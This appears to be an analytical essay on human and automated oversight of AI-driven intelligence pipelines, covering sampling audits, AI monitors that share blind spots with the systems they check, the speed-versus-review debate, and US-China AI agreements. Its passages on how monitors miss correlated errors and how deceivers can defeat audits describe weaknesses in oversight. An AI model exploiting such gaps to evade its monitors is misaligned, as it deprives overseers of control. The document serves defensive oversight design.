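Whether a commander should wait before acting on a report depends on what checking might reveal. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the report is false, acting on a false report does 100 units of harm, and each hour of waiting does 3 units of harm if the report is true. An hour's checking exposes a false report half the time. The first hour then prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units of harm on average and causes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it turns up nothing, the chance that the report is false falls to about 5 per cent. A second hour would prevent 2.6 units and cause 2.8, so the commander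 should wait one hour and then act. This assumes that somebody spends the hour looking for evidence, since waiting without checking would only delay the mistake.

A delay may let a target escape or give an opponent who knows about it time to strike. A service can limit these risks by delaying only steps that it cannot undo or that the other side might take for the start of an attack. It does not need to delay withdrawing, standing down or blocking for ten minutes.

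One side can also slow an exchange without the other's consent. If each side takes 30 seconds to respond to the other's last move, 26 rounds take 26 minutes. If one side instead waits an hour before each reply, they take more than a day. The opponent could make several moves in a row without waiting for a reply, but the delay would still keep the delaying side's machine from driving the escalation.

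### Audit by sampling

An agency can check a random sample of outputs to find out whether a pipeline has a fault. If a share p of the outputs is faulty, the chance of meeting at least one faulty output in n random checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one output in 1,000 is faulty, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty output, because 0.999ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about 3,000. At three minutes each, the checks take 150 hours, or a day's work for 19 people. One person checking 100 outputs a day would need a month. If the pipeline produces 10,000 outputs a day, about 300 faulty ones will have gone out by then.

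A checker may also see a faulty output without recognising the fault. A checker who spots only half the faults needs about 6,000 checks, and one who spots a twentieth needs 60,000. If a report describes a pier as empty, a checker who reopens the same satellite picture will see the same empty pier. The checker needs independent evidence, such as a radar image or the harbour's records. A deceiver will try to deny the checker that evidence by moving the ship before either satellite passes and falsifying the records. If the deception leaves no independent evidence to compare with the report, more checks will not find it.

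Ghanem suggests measuring how well reviewers do by planting known faults among the outputs. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults and also find three real ones, the sample probably contained about five real faults. But people can only plant the kinds of faults they have thought of, and a good deception may be of another kind. The estimate is therefore more reliable for faults caused by clouds or software errors than for those caused by an opponent.

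Ghanem also predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample catches more faults than approving every action, because people who have to approve everything stop looking. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, and the arithmetic is less favourable if the sample is purely random. A reviewer with five hours a day can spend three minutes on each of 100 outputs or 1.8 seconds on each of 10,000. The careful sample catches at most 1 per cent of the faults. Glancing at every output would do better if it caught more than 1 per cent, which it might for obvious errors.

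The sample becomes much more useful when staff choose part of it. If 200 of the day's 10,000 reports could lead to an action or reach a minister, checking all 200 takes ten hours. The other reports still need some random checks, or an opponent would learn to use the ones that look unimportant.

An audit takes place after the agents have acted. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that used AI agents. It describes setting the task and permissions beforehand, monitoring during a run, and auditing afterward as necessary but limited, because agents can quickly spread a small mistake across many systems. In intelligence work, an audit is mainly useful for showing the envelope's owner that the limits are too wide. It can protect readers of a particular report only if the service holds the report until someone has checked it.

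### AI systems that watch other AI systems

A second AI system can keep up with the first and check each action before it happens. It blocks actions that look wrong and refers doubtful cases to a person. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that such monitors are now common but that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

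A monitor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the system it watches. If a pipeline gets 2 per cent of 10,000 reports wrong and the monitor misses 10 per cent of errors, one might expect 20 wrong reports to get through. That is correct only if the two fail independently. Ghanem adapts an older model of software failure to write the general rule as

escape rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

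The covariance is positive when the pipeline and the monitor tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 reports concern hard cases, in which the pipeline is wrong 11 per cent of the time and the monitor misses 55 per cent of errors. For the other 9,000, the figures are 1 and 5 per cent. The averages are still 2 and 10 per cent, but about 65 wrong reports now get through instead of 20, and 60 of them are hard cases. An opponent has a strong incentive to make cases hard. If all 10,000 were hard, the same two programs would let 605 wrong reports through.

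Systems built on the same model, or trained on largely the same text, are likely to share such blind spots. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment by Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus, in which coding agents wrote 48 programs to the same specification. Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but the shared failures clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and colleagues combined five models' programs and got less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given. Both experiments tested code, so the figures do not carry over to intelligence reports, but the results suggest that using different models helps, though less than it would if the models failed independently.

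An agency can measure whether the monitor and the pipeline share blind spots. In the example they do, because the monitor misses about a third of the pipeline's own errors but only a tenth of errors that someone else planted at random. Changing suppliers may not close this gap, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text. The agency would also have to measure again after every update.

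Simpler software can check some facts without sharing a language model's weaknesses. A program can calculate whether a satellite was above the port at the time given in a report, or check whether a quoted sentence appears in the intercepted message, but it cannot determine whether the message's writer was lying. A human reviewer may have independent knowledge, but automation bias soon weakens that independence if the reviewer reads the monitor's verdict first. Ghanem proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The agency also needs a way to stop the pipeline that does not depend on either model, since an opponent who has found a shared weakness may have fooled both.

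### Does review lose the contest?

An opinion article that The Cipher Brief published in May 2026 makes the plainest case against human review. It argues that AI can help a person decide faster, but the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides, so an opponent who lets the machine decide will be orders of magnitude quicker. The article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026.

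The article also questions whether a reviewer can add anything without repeating the machine's work, which would lose the time the machine saved. Its example, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of American "digital escorts" to comply with Pentagon rules. The escorts entered changes to government systems on behalf of engineers in China. They often did not understand the changes, and a check like that slows the work without making it safer.

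Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, explained in 2024 how a check can decay to that point. People who face more decisions than they can make will approve them in bundles, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission, for instance to let it handle more cases alone. In the last essay of the same series, Hill and Gerras (2024) quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

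They are right about some actions. If attackers exploit a flaw within a day and a defender takes a week to approve the patch, the system is exposed for six days, and a more careful reviewer would only prolong that. The general conclusion depends on four premises.

Speed decides the outcome when the first move takes away the other side's options, as when an intruder copies a database before the defender can block the connection. It matters less when a service is deciding whether to trust a source. A service that takes an extra day usually loses only that day, whereas one that immediately trusts a source the opponent controls may be misled for years. Berlin took two days to endorse Garbo's report after the Normandy landings, and endorsing it within seconds would not have helped the Germans.

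The argument also assumes that the opponent's automation works. There is good evidence that it can in software security. Ghanem notes that in DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face unaided. But an attacking program gets a clear signal of success when a server accepts its password or runs its code, while an analysis program fooled by a forged document gets no signal that anything is wrong. A service that removes its reviewers therefore gains speed but becomes easier to deceive. If it then draws a dangerous conclusion within a second, its rival gains nothing by responding equally fast.

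Rivals may not remove their human reviewers. Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to want autonomous weapons because their populations are shrinking, their leaders fear their own militaries, and they fear falling behind the United States. These are plausible reasons to replace soldiers, but weaker reasons to stop checking intelligence. Leaders who worry about losing control of officers may also worry about losing control of software. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China sees AI partly as a risk to the regime and the party. Both sides could end up dropping review because each guessed that the other already had.

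Finally, the general argument assumes that all actions need the same speed. Suppose a machine makes 100 decisions and gets 95 right, with each correct decision worth 10 units. Review takes so long that half the opportunities expire, but the reviewer stops four of every five remaining mistakes. Whether review is worthwhile then depends on how much harm a mistake does.

| Cost of each mistake | Total without review | Total with review |
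|---|---|---|
| 20 units (reversible) | 850 | 465 |
| 300 units (irreversible) | −550 | 325 |

The machine should act alone in the first case and wait for review in the second, even though review loses half the opportunities in both. The Cipher Brief's article largely accepts this distinction. It rejects a blanket requirement for a human in the loop and calls for different rules for reversible and irreversible actions.

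Its dilemma about the reviewer is also too strict. Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, and a reviewer can test the one fact a conclusion rests on without repeating the analysis. Hill and Gerras's evidence counts mainly against asking for approval too often. The harm comes from tired staff bundling actions in secret, not from a commander openly approving a bundle of similar actions in advance, with limits, as in an action envelope.

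Even some advocates of speed want firm limits. In CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained*, the head of Owl Cyber Defense, a security company with a commercial interest in the argument, argues for taking people out of the tactical loop in cyber defence but keeping boundaries that people have set. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that commanders who cannot limit what an autonomous system may do will not be able to field it with confidence. A service without workable limits may therefore have fast machines that its commanders are afraid to use.

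### Agreements between rivals

Rivals could also agree to slow down together. Shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, US officials proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned further talks on AI by November.

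Lonergan describes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and have no means of enforcement or verification. According to the Chinese account of the summit, "AI must be kept under human control". In 2024 the two countries made a similar statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is valuable, but it does not cover the intelligence behind the decision, so a president could keep full control of the decision and still base it on a warning that nobody had checked.

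A hotline suits accidents better than espionage. A government that reports an intrusion tells the intruder it has been detected, and a government that admits to one exposes its own operation. Either might also use the line to deceive. A narrower request might work, in which one side sends the address of a machine that is causing dangerous effects and asks the other to have it stopped, without accusing anyone. The other side could pass the request to its agencies and companies without saying whose machine it was. The sender could then check whether the activity ended. Intelligence services would still keep quiet about most intrusions, but they might use such a channel for an AI agent that was disrupting a hospital or a missile warning system.

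Binding limits are further off. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of AI arms control, though nobody knew how it might work. Hill and Gerras think arms control will probably not stop the development of autonomous military AI but could prevent a costly and destabilising arms race.

A promise to keep a person in the loop would be especially hard to verify, because outsiders can see what a system does but not who approved it. If a system answers every probe within a second, nobody is approving the answers, but a slow answer proves little because a program can be set to wait. Rivals might do better to agree on a minimum delay, such as an hour between one disruptive action and the next by the same side. The target could check this in its own logs if it knew who was responsible for each action. The delay would slow an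 escalation even if nobody used it for review.

Each side could also keep a sealed log of human approvals and give the other a digital fingerprint of it every day. If one side opened part of its log after a crisis, the other could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered those entries since they were fingerprinted, but not that the entries were true or that the log was complete. Random inspections would provide stronger evidence. If one action in 100 broke the rules, inspectors would need to check about 300 actions for a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. But they would have to choose those actions from a complete record of secret operations, which no service is likely to show a rival.

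Limits on what agents may target require less disclosure. Two governments could agree to keep automated agents out of each other's nuclear command and warning systems. Each could search its own systems for intruders, though it might miss some and would struggle to prove who had sent the ones it found. Both would have a stronger incentive than usual to comply, because a false warning in either country's system could kill people in both.
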